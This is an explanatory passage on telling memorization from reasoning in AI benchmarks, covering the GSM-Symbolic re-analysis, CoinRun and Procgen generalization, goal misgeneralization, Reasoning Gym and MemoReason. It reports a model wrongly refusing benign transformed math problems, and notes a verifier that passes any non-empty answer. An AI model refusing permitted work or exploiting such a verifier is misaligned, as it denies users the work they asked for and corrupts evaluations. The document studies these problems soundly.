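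Mirzadeh and colleagues tested for significance by comparing the 50 variant scores with the original score, which they treated as a fixed number even though it also comes from a single set of 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini's variant scores have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so their average has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the original score of 88% is 12 standard errors above that average. Compared with single sets, however, the original score is only 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and about four of the 50 variant sets should lie at least that far from the average by chance.

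The ICLR post therefore recommends a test that allows for error in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under the post's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, a solver that understands a school problem should solve it whatever the names are, so a model that solves some instances and fails others has not understood it. The post replies, in effect, that turning a word problem into a sequence of operations requires reasoning, but carrying out the operations is more mechanical, and people make slips in it too.

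The scores vary less between sets than the simple formula predicts. For Gemma 2 9B, with 79% accuracy, the predicted standard deviation is about 4 points, but the observed one was 3. This can happen when a model nearly always solves some templates and nearly always fails others. A model that always solves 70 of 100 templates, never solves 10 and has an even chance on the other 20 would average 80%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, because only the results on those 20 can vary.

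The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because their results are not independent. If they were, and each model were equally likely to score above or below its variant average, at least 21 of 25 would score above it only about once in 2,200 trials. But all 25 models answered the same 100 original problems, and many of the models are closely related. If those problems happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly all the models would show a drop, whether or not any of them had seen the problems before.

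### The 2026 re-analysis

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the 25 models again. They left out OpenAI's four models and one that they could not get to work. For each model, they fitted a mixed model, a regression that combines an effect common to all questions with a separate adjustment for each template:

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *bV* + *u*ₜ

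Here *P* is the probability of a correct answer, *V* is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and *u*ₜ is the adjustment for template *t*, which is high for easy templates and low for hard ones. *b* measures the change from originals to variants. For Phi-2, the estimated odds of a correct answer on a variant are 0.23 times the odds on the original. If Phi-2 has a 50% chance of answering an original correctly, its chance on a variant is about 19%.

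Długosz and colleagues used a bootstrap to test how far chance could explain each estimate. They drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, refitted the model, and repeated this 2,000 times. If *b* often changed sign, the drop depended on which templates happened to be in the test. They resampled whole templates because the 50 instances of each template are not independent of one another.

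Performance changed significantly at the 5% level for 8 of the 20 models. Running 20 tests makes false positives more likely, and after a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant. The table compares some of the results with the original study's. Scores are in percent, and *p*-values are uncorrected.

| Model | Original study: originals, variants | Re-analysis: originals, variants | *p*-value in re-analysis |
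| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 53, 41.4 | 60, 39.7 | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88, 82.1 | 87, 79.4 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87, 79.1 | 69, 61.1 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61, 74.6 | 55, 47.4 | 0.026 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 44, 40.0 | 33, 35.5 | 0.511 |
| Gemma 7B | 50, 25.6 | 48, 47.7 | 0.954 |

Some of the scores differ greatly between the studies. Długosz and colleagues suspect that developers had updated the models in the meantime, or that small details of the prompts differed. But the original study's table of results also seems to contain copying errors. In five cases, a base model and its instruction-tuned version (the same model with further training to follow instructions) have identical variant scores and standard deviations. One of these models, Gemma 7B, had the largest published drop from originals to variants, at 24.4 points, but dropped only 0.3 points in the re-analysis.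 Another, Llama 3 8B, appeared to gain 13.6 points on the variants but lost 7.6 when Długosz and colleagues tested it.

The re-analysis doesn't rule out a drop in the other 12 models. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. With only 100 originals, a drop of that size is hard to distinguish from chance. Even the 7.1-point drop for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B wasn't statistically significant. Drawing more instances from the same templates would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from having only one original per template. At 80% accuracy, making templates for all 1,319 GSM8K test problems would reduce the standard error on the originals from 4 points to 1.1.

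### Larger numbers in the variants

Długosz and colleagues also tested whether the variants contained larger numbers. They compared the whole numbers in the question texts using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the greatest difference between two cumulative distributions. It was 0.12, so for some threshold, the share of numbers at or below it was 12 percentage points higher in the originals than in the variants. The reported *p*-value of less than 0.001 is probably too small, because the test treats numbers from the same template as independent. Still, the toys template shows how such a shift can arise.

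Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this possibility. They found more three-digit answers and fewer one- and two-digit answers in the variants, but concluded that the range had not grown significantly and that modern models could handle such numbers. They also checked the equations in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic.

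This difference is small, but errors accumulate over several steps. If a problem takes four equations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, these rates give 95.7% and 93.4% correct answers, a difference of 2.3 points. The model's drop was 7.9 points as published and 3.4 in the re-analysis. Arithmetic errors could therefore explain a good part of the 3.4-point drop, but a smaller share of the 7.9-point drop.

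The ICLR post estimates the effect of larger numbers on accuracy for the toys template. In its tests, two models added pairs of numbers, and their accuracy fell as the numbers got longer and required more carrying. From these results, the post estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three operations in the toys problem right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges, but 86.6% of the time with smaller ranges that include the original values. The difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. The estimate covers a single template, so it shows that larger numbers can cause a drop of this size, but not that they did so across the benchmark.

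Długosz and colleagues tested this across all the templates. They measured the size of the numbers in a question by adding up their base-10 logarithms. The sum is 5.1 for the original toys problem (31, 8, 9 and 62) and 7.4 for Valeria's version (71, 47, 30 and 238). When they added this measure to the regression for the eight models with significant drops, larger numbers went with lower accuracy in four of them. The drop was no longer significant in half of the eight: Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 2B, and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B v0.1.

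The loss of significance doesn't mean that number size explains the whole drop in these models. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, where 1 would mean no drop, so number size seems to account for much of the drop. For Gemma 2B, it moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, yet the drop was no longer significant. The measure of number size is also crude, because it ignores fractions, decimals and the kind of calculation required.

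### Prompts that take over the arithmetic

To test the role of arithmetic more directly, Długosz and colleagues had the eight models write a short Python program for each problem, then ran the programs. Phi-2, which had the largest drop, had solved 60% of the originals and 39.7% of the variants with the standard prompt. With programs, it solved 63% and 66.6%. It could evidently translate the variants into the right operations, so its 20-point drop doesn't show that it couldn't reason about them.

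But this doesn't rule out memorization. If Phi-2 had seen the worked solutions to the originals, it could have recalled the intermediate results as well as the steps. It would then have made fewer arithmetic mistakes on the originals, and having a computer do the arithmetic would have removed that advantage. Phi-2's drop with the standard prompt remained significant after the control for number size, which is consistent with this explanation. The standard prompt also led Phi-2 to return many empty answers, so part of its low score may be unrelated to arithmetic or memory.

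Długosz and colleagues also reworded the worked examples in the prompt without changing the questions. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, the drop from the original problems to the variants was significant only with the standard wording. The researchers attribute this to patterns learned from training data, because they found no other explanation. Recall of the original problems doesn't explain Gemma 2 9B's results well. With a prompt that lists the given quantities before the solution, its score rose slightly on the originals, from 69% to 72%, and more on the variants, from 61.1% to 71.2%. A prompt that interfered with recall should have lowered its score on the originals. Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that some models may simply be very sensitive to the format of the prompt.

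The re-analysis covers only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, none of them recent as of 2026, so its results for particular models may not carry over to newer or larger ones. In the original study, GPT-4o and o1-mini had no appreciable drop, while o1-preview lost 3.3 points. For models that score this high, a small gap is weak evidence against contamination, because a model that can solve nearly every variant would score about the same on the originals whether or not it had seen them.

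## Procedurally generated environments

In GSM-Symbolic, people wrote the original problems and a program produced the variants, so the two sets can differ in difficulty as well as in familiarity. Using one program to generate both the training and test tasks avoids this problem. Researchers first built such programs on a large scale for video games, to test reinforcement learning, in which an agent is rewarded for certain results and gradually takes the rewarded actions more often.

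### How an agent memorizes a game

The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games, was for years a standard test of reinforcement learning. Agents trained and were tested on the same games, which look nearly identical on every attempt. If a game also responds the same way each time, a series of button presses that worked once will work again. An agent can then score well by learning which button to press on each familiar screen, without learning how to judge a jump or avoid an enemy.

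Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, showed how misleading agents' scores on their training levels can be. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, with each attempt starting at the first level and continuing until the agent failed. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When tested on random sequences of levels, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

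### CoinRun

Two years earlier, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) had introduced CoinRun, a simple game with separate training and test levels. The player's character starts at the far left of a level, must get past obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right.

A seed determines the whole level. The program picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. There are about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible seeds, so a randomly chosen test level is very unlikely to be one of the training levels.

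The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and gave one further group a new random level on every attempt. All the agents trained for 256 million time steps. The researchers then compared the percentage of levels that each agent solved in its training set with the percentage it solved among new levels. The difference is the generalization gap:

generalization gap = score on training levels − score on new levels

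The table gives the results for two neural networks, averaged over five runs. The gaps come from the unrounded scores.

| Training levels | Small network: training, new | Gap | Larger network: training, new | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.5, 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4, 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9, 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2, 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7, 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7, 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2, 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7, 95.9 | 1.8 |
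| 16,000 | 89.2, 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0, 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9, 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1, 98.3 | −0.2 |

With 100 training levels, the two networks did equally badly on new levels. With more training levels, the larger network's gap shrank much faster, even though it also scored higher on the training levels. One might instead expect a larger network to memorize more and so have a larger gap.

The number of training levels an agent needs to do well on new ones depends on the game. In a maze game from the same study, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those but only 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes. When agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels, covering random patches of the screen improved their scores on new levels, as did several other standard remedies for overfitting. Making the agents' actions more random helped more than any one of those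 remedies, perhaps because a memorized series of actions is less useful when some of the actions change.

### Procgen

Procgen, which the same group released in 2019, extends this approach to 16 games. In one, a mouse searches for cheese in a maze of between 3×3 and 25×25 squares. In another, a fish grows by eating smaller fish and must avoid larger ones. The seed determines the backgrounds and artwork and, depending on the game, the level layout, the positions of objects or when enemies appear. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable, but they don't guarantee that every level is.

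In the standard test of generalization, agents train on 500 levels of a game at the hard setting, or 200 at the easy setting, and then play levels from the full range of seeds. Because the games award points differently, the researchers convert an average score *R* into a normalized score:

(*R* − *R*min)/(*R*max − *R*min)

*R*max is roughly the best achievable score, and *R*min is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. In CoinRun, the coin is worth 10 points and *R*min is 5, so a blind agent gets the coin about half the time. An agent that gets it in 75% of levels has a normalized score of only 0.5.

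Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost all the games, the agents strongly overfitted small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and unseen levels. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point also raised the training score, although a larger set is harder to memorize. Cobbe and colleagues think this happens because a varied set contains levels that prepare the agent for harder ones. In some games the gap was small because the agents played badly on both training and unseen levels, so a small gap is a good sign only if the scores are high.

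To study model size, the researchers made their network's layers two and four times as wide, which gave it about 4 and 16 times as many parameters. The larger networks learned faster and, after training on 500 levels, did better on new ones. A smaller network of a type common in Atari research almost completely failed to learn.

A training method can also overfit, because researchers may keep adjusting it until it works well on the 16 public games. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition that guarded against this with four more games that the participants never saw. The teams submitted code for training agents rather than finished agents. In the final round, the organizers used the code to train an agent for each of the 20 games and tested it on 1,000 random levels.

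One track of this round allowed 200 training levels per game, and the other had no limit. Both allowed 8 million time steps. The winning team's normalized score was 0.61 with 200 levels and 0.77 without a limit, while the organizers' baseline scored 0.20 and 0.37. The entrant who came second without a limit came eighth with 200 levels. Teams could submit different code to the two tracks, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the results suggest that learning quickly and generalizing from few levels are partly separate strengths.

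### Known and unknown training sets

The generalization gap resembles the variant gap but is much easier to interpret. In Procgen, the experimenter chooses the training levels and knows that the agent hasn't practiced on the test levels. Both sets come from the same generator, so they are equally difficult on average. A particular set of 100 levels may be easier than usual by chance, but the CoinRun researchers reduced this risk by generating new training sets for each of their five runs. They also found that the gap shrank as they added training levels, which is strong evidence that having too few levels caused it.

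A researcher who tests a finished language model usually can't do any of this. The developer rarely publishes the training data, so outsiders don't know whether the original tasks were in it.

Even in Procgen, the gap between training and test performance doesn't show whether the agent memorized sequences of actions or learned a rule that happens to work on the training levels, such as jumping whenever a certain background appears. The gap therefore measures overfitting to the training levels, which includes memorizing action sequences but is broader.

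### The moved coin

With unlimited training levels, the CoinRun agents had practically no generalization gap. This does not show that they had learned to collect coins, because the generator always places the coin at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on ordinary levels and then placed the coin at random locations. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, while still avoiding obstacles competently.

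Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Collecting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward during training, so the agent could have learned either goal. It might also have learned to run to the wall behind the coin. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. Agents that reached the wall ran straight through it in all 114 cases, so moving right describes their behavior better than running to the wall.

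An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about the same problem, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference might be entirely because the trained agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, readers could easily mistake 59% for partial success at finding coins.

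Testing on any number of new seeds would not have exposed this failure, because the generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The agents had learned a procedure that worked on every generated level, rather than memorizing individual levels, and they didn't check whether it still applied, like the solver who uses the two-price routine on a phone call with three prices.

Even a little variation in the coin's position during training helps. When Langosco and colleagues randomized the position in 2% of the training levels, the agents followed the coin much more reliably. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find it wherever it was placed.

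A small amount of variation isn't always enough, though. In the maze game, Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to that corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. The agents improved as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The feature that stays fixed across training mazes can also be a proportion. Langosco and colleagues adapted another Procgen game so that agents collected keys and earned rewards for opening chests. The training mazes had different layouts, but each contained twice as many chests as keys. The test mazes contained twice as many keys as chests, and the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of the keys were useless.

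It is debatable whether a level with a moved coin still poses the same task. The rule for earning the reward is unchanged, but the agent could not have learned from its training which of the two goals its designers intended. This ambiguity is clearer in another maze experiment, where agents trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure only if the designers wanted the agents to find lines rather than yellow objects. A person with the same training might also be unsure which was meant.

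Making the generator more varied has its own difficulties. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, points out that the designer still has to make an arbitrary assumption about how often each feature occurs, and that useful levels can become very rare in a large space of possible ones. If a feature occurs in one level out of 1,000, a test with 1,000 random levels has a 37% chance of missing it.

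Jiang's remedy is to let agents repeat the levels from which they seem likely to learn the most. This significantly reduced the generalization gap in 7 of the 16 Procgen games, and in 10 when Jiang combined it with another method. But repeating levels can't help if the generator never moves the coin. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) had already warned that generated levels can stop an agent from overfitting to particular levels, but that it may then overfit to the generator's distribution.

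### Generators for text problems

The same approach is now common for language models. *RLVE* (2025) describes a verifiable environment as three parts, *E* = (*I*, *P*, *R*), where *I* is a template for the question, *P* is a problem generator and *R* is a verifier. In a sorting task, the template asks the model to put a list of numbers in ascending order, the generator chooses the numbers, and the verifier is a program that checks the answer. A difficulty level *d* controls the length of the list. *TRON* (2026) applies the idea to visual reasoning, with 520 environments.

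Many problems have several correct answers, so a verifier often has to do more than compare the answer with a stored one. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) presents 50 generators whose verifiers run a proposed plan to see whether it reaches the goal, test the programs the model writes, and ignore the order of elements in a set.

Reasoning Gym (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best-known collections, with more than 100 generators with verifiers for tasks ranging from algebra and logic to graphs and games. Some of its settings are radicals, which control difficulty, such as the number of nodes in a graph. Others control style, such as the names of variables, and are meant to be incidentals.

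Stojanovski and colleagues overstate their case when they say that Reasoning Gym removes concerns about memorization because no two instances are identical. A generator can run out of new instances at its easiest settings. For example, there are only 1,000 different lists of three digits to sort. Even if every instance is new, a model can still have memorized the procedure. And as in CoinRun, new instances do not test the effect of features that the generator keeps fixed.

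Some generators vary a task's rules as well as its starting position. For planning tasks, Sileo and colleagues generate the types of object, the possible actions, and each action's conditions and effects. A model therefore can't rely on a routine for a familiar puzzle such as stacking blocks, though it may still have learned the general form of these planning problems.

The score of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 71.9% on coding tasks and by 33.8% on graph tasks when Stojanovski and colleagues switched from easy to hard settings. They suggest that models may be recognizing and applying solution templates instead of reasoning robustly. But larger graphs and longer programs need more steps, which could explain the fall by itself.

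Comparing the same model with and without extended reasoning is more informative. Sileo and colleagues did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model. With extended reasoning, it scored at least 0.90 out of 1 on 18 of the 50 tasks, but its average on those 18 fell to 0.61 without it. The model had the same stored knowledge in both modes, and recalling a finished answer shouldn't require long reasoning, so the improvement probably comes from working out the problems.

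A mistake in a program that generates tasks can affect every instance. Sileo and colleagues had language models review the code of several collections and attempt some of the easiest instances, then checked the suspected errors themselves. They confirmed serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks. One verifier gives full marks for any answer that isn't empty, so a model can get a perfect score without recalling or working out anything. In SynLogic, another collection of logic puzzles, they found a generator whose stated conditions can contradict its stored solution. They note that the review was neither independent nor blinded, and that they had already corrected their own tasks, so the numbers are not a fair ranking.

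### Training on the generator

Developers use these generators for training as well as testing. If a model has trained on a generator, new seeds work like new levels in CoinRun. They show whether the model can solve more instances of that task, but not whether it has gained a broader skill. Results on new seeds are also weak evidence that a model hasn't trained on the generator, and training on variants can defeat the check altogether. Someone who tests another developer's model with a public generator usually doesn't know whether the model has trained on it.

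Researchers who control the training can hold out whole tasks instead of seeds. For example, *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes training on 13 kinds of Reasoning Gym task, then testing separately on harder instances of those tasks and on kinds of problem not used in training.

Stojanovski and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on several tasks from one category and tested it on a held-out task from the same category. Its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra and from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic. The gains were only 2.0 points in cognition tasks and 3.3 in games. Each test set had 50 problems, so one problem is worth 2 points and these two smaller gains could easily be chance.

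Some skills carried over to other categories. Training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Other combinations had little effect, and a few lowered accuracy slightly. Results on ordinary benchmarks were also mixed. After training on generated mathematics tasks, Qwen's score on MATH rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but a small Llama model gained only 1.1 points. Both models gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, which is less than half the standard error of either score.

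More recent studies confirm that transfer depends on how similar the tasks are. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), an agent practiced on several families of generated problems. Its average score rose by 0.56 on held-out problems from those families and by 0.63 on similar families that it hadn't practiced. The gains were smaller, 0.24 and 0.16, on two groups of less similar families, which required a different kind of decision or restricted how the agent could investigate.

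A high score on a generator after training doesn't guarantee much transfer. Sileo and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 95 Reasoning Gym tasks. Performance elsewhere improved most after training on tasks where the model ended with intermediate scores. Training on tasks it mastered completely helped no more than training on others. The researchers suggest that the model may have mastered only a narrow range of possible answers.

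Training a model on some tasks can make it worse at others. *MindTopo* (2026) trained models on four of five generated visual reasoning tasks and then tested them on three further tasks. On three-dimensional mazes, the trained models scored between 18.6% and 20.3%, about the same as the untrained model's 18.4%. On another of the three tasks, they scored between 0.4% and 6.5%, compared with 19.6% for the untrained model.

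## What a fall in score shows

Unlike experimenters who train their own agents on generated games, people who test someone else's language model usually have to infer lookup from two scores, one on the original tasks and a lower one on the variants. This inference requires four assumptions:

- The variants are as hard as the originals for a solver with no memory of them.
- Lookup raises the score on the originals but not on the variants.
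- Nothing else differs between the two tests, such as the format, the number of refusals or the scoring.
- The gap is larger than chance would produce.

The assumption of equal difficulty can fail, as with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic. The other three assumptions can fail too. A failure can create a gap in scores even when the model did not look up a memorized solution, or it can hide lookup that did occur.

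### How much lookup adds to a score

Suppose a model looks up a share *m* of the original answers, always correctly, and works out everything else. When it works out a task, it succeeds with probability *p* on the originals and *p′* on the variants. Its accuracy is then *m* + (1 − *m*)*p* on the originals and *p′* on the variants, so the variant gap is

gap = *m*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *p′*).

Lookup contributes *m*(1 − *p*) to the fall in score. The factor is 1 − *p* because looking up an answer gains nothing on a task the model would have solved anyway. The rest of the fall, *p* − *p′*, is the difficulty shift, which would appear even if the model had looked up nothing.

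With *m* = 10% and *p* = *p′* = 80%, the model scores 82% on the originals and 80% on the variants, a gap of only 2 points. Another model might get the same scores without looking up any answers, because the variants are slightly harder for it. If the variants were instead slightly easier and the first model solved 82% of them, there would be no gap, even though it had looked up 10% of the original answers.

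This calculation assumes that the model looks up easy and hard tasks equally often. If it doesn't, the *p* in the lookup term has to be the rate at which the model would have solved the tasks it looked up. The table shows how much this matters when *m* is 10% and the model can work out 80% of the tasks in either version.

| Tasks the model looks up | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on variants | Gap |
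| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only tasks it couldn't solve | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Easy and hard tasks equally often | 82% | 80% | 2 points |
| Only tasks it would have solved anyway | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

Real cases could come close to either extreme. An agent that searches the web only when it gets stuck will mostly look up tasks it can't solve. A model that remembers a benchmark's most widely copied problems may mostly know the answers to easy ones. A gap of 2 points with no difficulty shift therefore suggests that the model looked up at least 2% of the answers, but sets no useful upper limit on that share.

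The gain from looking up answers also shrinks as models improve. A model that can work out 98% of the tasks gains only one percentage point by looking up a random half of the answers.

The formula also assumes that the model works out every variant. A model that recognizes a variant and repeats the original answer gets tasks wrong that it could have solved. If the model in the first example did this for all the answers it had looked up, its accuracy on the variants would fall from 80% to 72% and the gap would grow from 2 points to 10. The gap shrinks if lookup also helps on the variants, for example because the model has stored a procedure.

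Small gaps are also hard to distinguish from chance. If accuracy is about 80% and the results on the originals and variants are independent, the gap has a standard error of √(0.32/*n*), where *n* is the number of tasks in each set. A gap of 2 points needs about 3,100 tasks in each set to be significant at the 5% level. A test that compares each original with its own variant usually needs fewer, since a task that is hard in one version tends to be hard in the other.

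### Refusals and scrambled text

Several recent studies have measured large drops in score that have little to do with recalling memorized solutions. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) changes only the presentation of problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Its 13 transformations keep the numbers, the logic and the answer. One reverses the letters of every word. Another alternates the words of two problems, of which the model should solve only one. A third writes the text into a grid, left to right on the first line, right to left on the next, and so on. Where the text needs decoding, the prompt explains the rule.

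Accuracy fell by an average of only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the leading models of early 2026. Open models did much worse, including Qwen3-30B, which dropped by 47%, and Nemotron-7B, which dropped by 53%. But Claude 4.6 Opus, also a leading model at the time, dropped by 52%.

Claude's and Nemotron-7B's scores fell by about the same amount, but for different reasons. Claude refused most of the prompts that involved rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged them as attempts to get around its rules. Nemotron-7B tried to solve the problems and failed. When the text was arranged around the edge of a rectangle, the model wrote 27,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average and got every problem wrong. Golikov and colleagues counted any response that reached the limit of 32,000 tokens as a failure, so some answers might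 have been correct with a higher limit.

Refusals alone can produce a large gap. Suppose a model solves 90% of the originals, refuses half of the variants and solves 90% of the rest. It scores 45% on the variants, although it is just as accurate on the tasks it attempts. Testers can avoid confusion by reporting refusals, unfinished responses and wrong answers separately. Calculating accuracy only on attempted tasks is less reliable, because a model may refuse harder tasks more often.

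Decoding a transformed problem is extra work for a language model, much like the extra counting in a permuted alphabet. Golikov and colleagues argue that their transformations keep the difficulty constant, since a person with pen, paper and the rule can easily undo them. But on the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text snaked through the rows of a grid and 65% when it snaked through the columns. The problems and answers were the same, so a memorized answer would have been equally useful once the model had decoded the text. Reading down a column is probably harder for a system that receives text line by line.

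In another experiment, Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated problems, each in its ordinary form, in the same prompt. All the open models were less accurate on the last problem when they had to solve others first. A score can therefore fall without any change to the task, so a fair comparison has to present originals and variants in the same way.

### Real and invented facts

The benchmark *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, September 2026) gives better evidence that familiar content helps current models. It has 12 questions on each of 100 introductions from Wikipedia-style documents, most about well-known subjects such as the Apollo program. Each document also has ten fictitious versions, which replace its people, places, organizations, dates and numbers. Rules kept these versions coherent. For example, the numbers of dead and injured still had to add up to the total casualties,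 events had to stay in order, and new numbers had to be close to the old ones.

The models had to answer from the document alone. In one fictitious version, a country called Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and a body called the Sovereign Pact Stability Council forms in 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events, and the answer is 11.

Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models. When the answer to a reasoning question changed with the facts, all nine scored significantly lower on the fictitious documents, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model overall, lost 7.8 points. When the answer stayed the same, only three models scored significantly lower.

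This contrast makes it less likely that the fictitious documents were simply harder to read, because both kinds of question used the same documents. That explanation remains possible, since questions with changing answers depend more directly on the new names and numbers, and a model may track Velanthor and its council less accurately than a familiar country.

Grading errors are unlikely to explain the drops. Another language model judged the answers that didn't match the answer key exactly, and it agreed with a human grader on all 200 answers checked. Its error rate could still be almost 2%, but that is small compared with a drop of 6.5 points.

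It is less clear that lookup caused the drops. When models failed on the fictitious versions of reasoning questions, they gave the original answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the errors. This is good evidence that the models rarely answered the new questions from memory, but they could still have looked up answers to the original questions. A model that looks up some of the original answers and works out every variant can score higher on the originals without ever repeating an old answer on a variant.

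Other results are more direct evidence against lookup. Tighidet and colleagues replaced only the dates and numbers in some documents and asked questions whose answers didn't change. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 4.45 points lower, even though the familiar names remained as cues for recall and any memorized answer was still correct.

If repeated exposure to the facts caused the drop, documents with names that appear often in the training data of OLMo-3-7B-Think should show larger drops. There was no sign of this: the correlation between name frequency and the size of the drop was −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.03. However, average name frequency is only a rough measure of what a model remembers.

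From low to medium reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 90.75% to 94.25% on the factual questions and from 87.65% to 89.90% on the fictitious ones, so the gap grew from 3.10 to 4.35 points. If lookup caused the gap and the model looked up equally many answers at both levels, better reasoning should have made the gap smaller, because lookup would have helped on fewer tasks. But the change in the gap was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence against lookup as the cause.

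*MemoReason* shows convincingly that familiarity with the content matters, but it doesn't show that models recall the answers. A model's knowledge of the world may make a document easier to follow even when the model does all the reasoning. That would be a difficulty shift, and a test with unfamiliar names would underestimate how well the model reasons about familiar subjects.

The results also show that a single failure means little. For every 1,000 comparisons between a factual question and one of its fictitious versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from a right answer to a wrong one about 53 times and from a wrong answer to a right one about 19 times. The gap in accuracy is the difference between these two numbers. Tighidet and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole documents, for the same reason that Długosz and colleagues resampled whole templates.

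### Memorizing puzzles and learning to solve them

Even when lookup causes a gap, the model may be able to solve many of the tasks without it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says, "Bob is a knave," and Bob says, "We are both knaves." Bob must be a knave, because a knight could not truthfully call himself one. Ann's statement is therefore true, so she is a knight.

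Now suppose Bob says instead, "At least one of us is a knave." If Ann were a knight, Bob would be a knave who had told the truth, which is impossible. Ann must be the knave this time, and Bob the knight. The change is tiny and the method is the same, but the answer is reversed. Xie and colleagues used a program to make changes of this kind, and measured memorization with the score

(puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles.

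They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, training them further on 1,000 puzzles for each number of people from three to eight, and 200 puzzles for two people. GPT-4o-mini then solved nearly all of its training puzzles, but the models often failed when a puzzle changed slightly. On training puzzles with eight people, memorization scores reached about 50%.

Ordinary unreliability can't explain a score that high, because a model that solves every version of every puzzle with the same probability *p*, independently each time, has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 25%. The models also generally failed less often after a change when they hadn't trained on the original puzzle. This makes memorization the most likely explanation for much of the gap.

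But the same training made the models better at new puzzles. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. Xie and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with answers but no worked solutions. It then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none.

During training, Llama 3 8B's memorization score rose, but after a change, it failed a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved. In a hypothetical case, a model early in training solves 40 of 100 puzzles and fails 30 of those 40 after a change, so its score is 30%. Later, it solves all 100 and fails 50 after a change. Its score rises to 50%, but the share of solved puzzles it fails drops from 75% to 50%. The model has memorized more, but it also solves 50 puzzles in both versions instead of 10.

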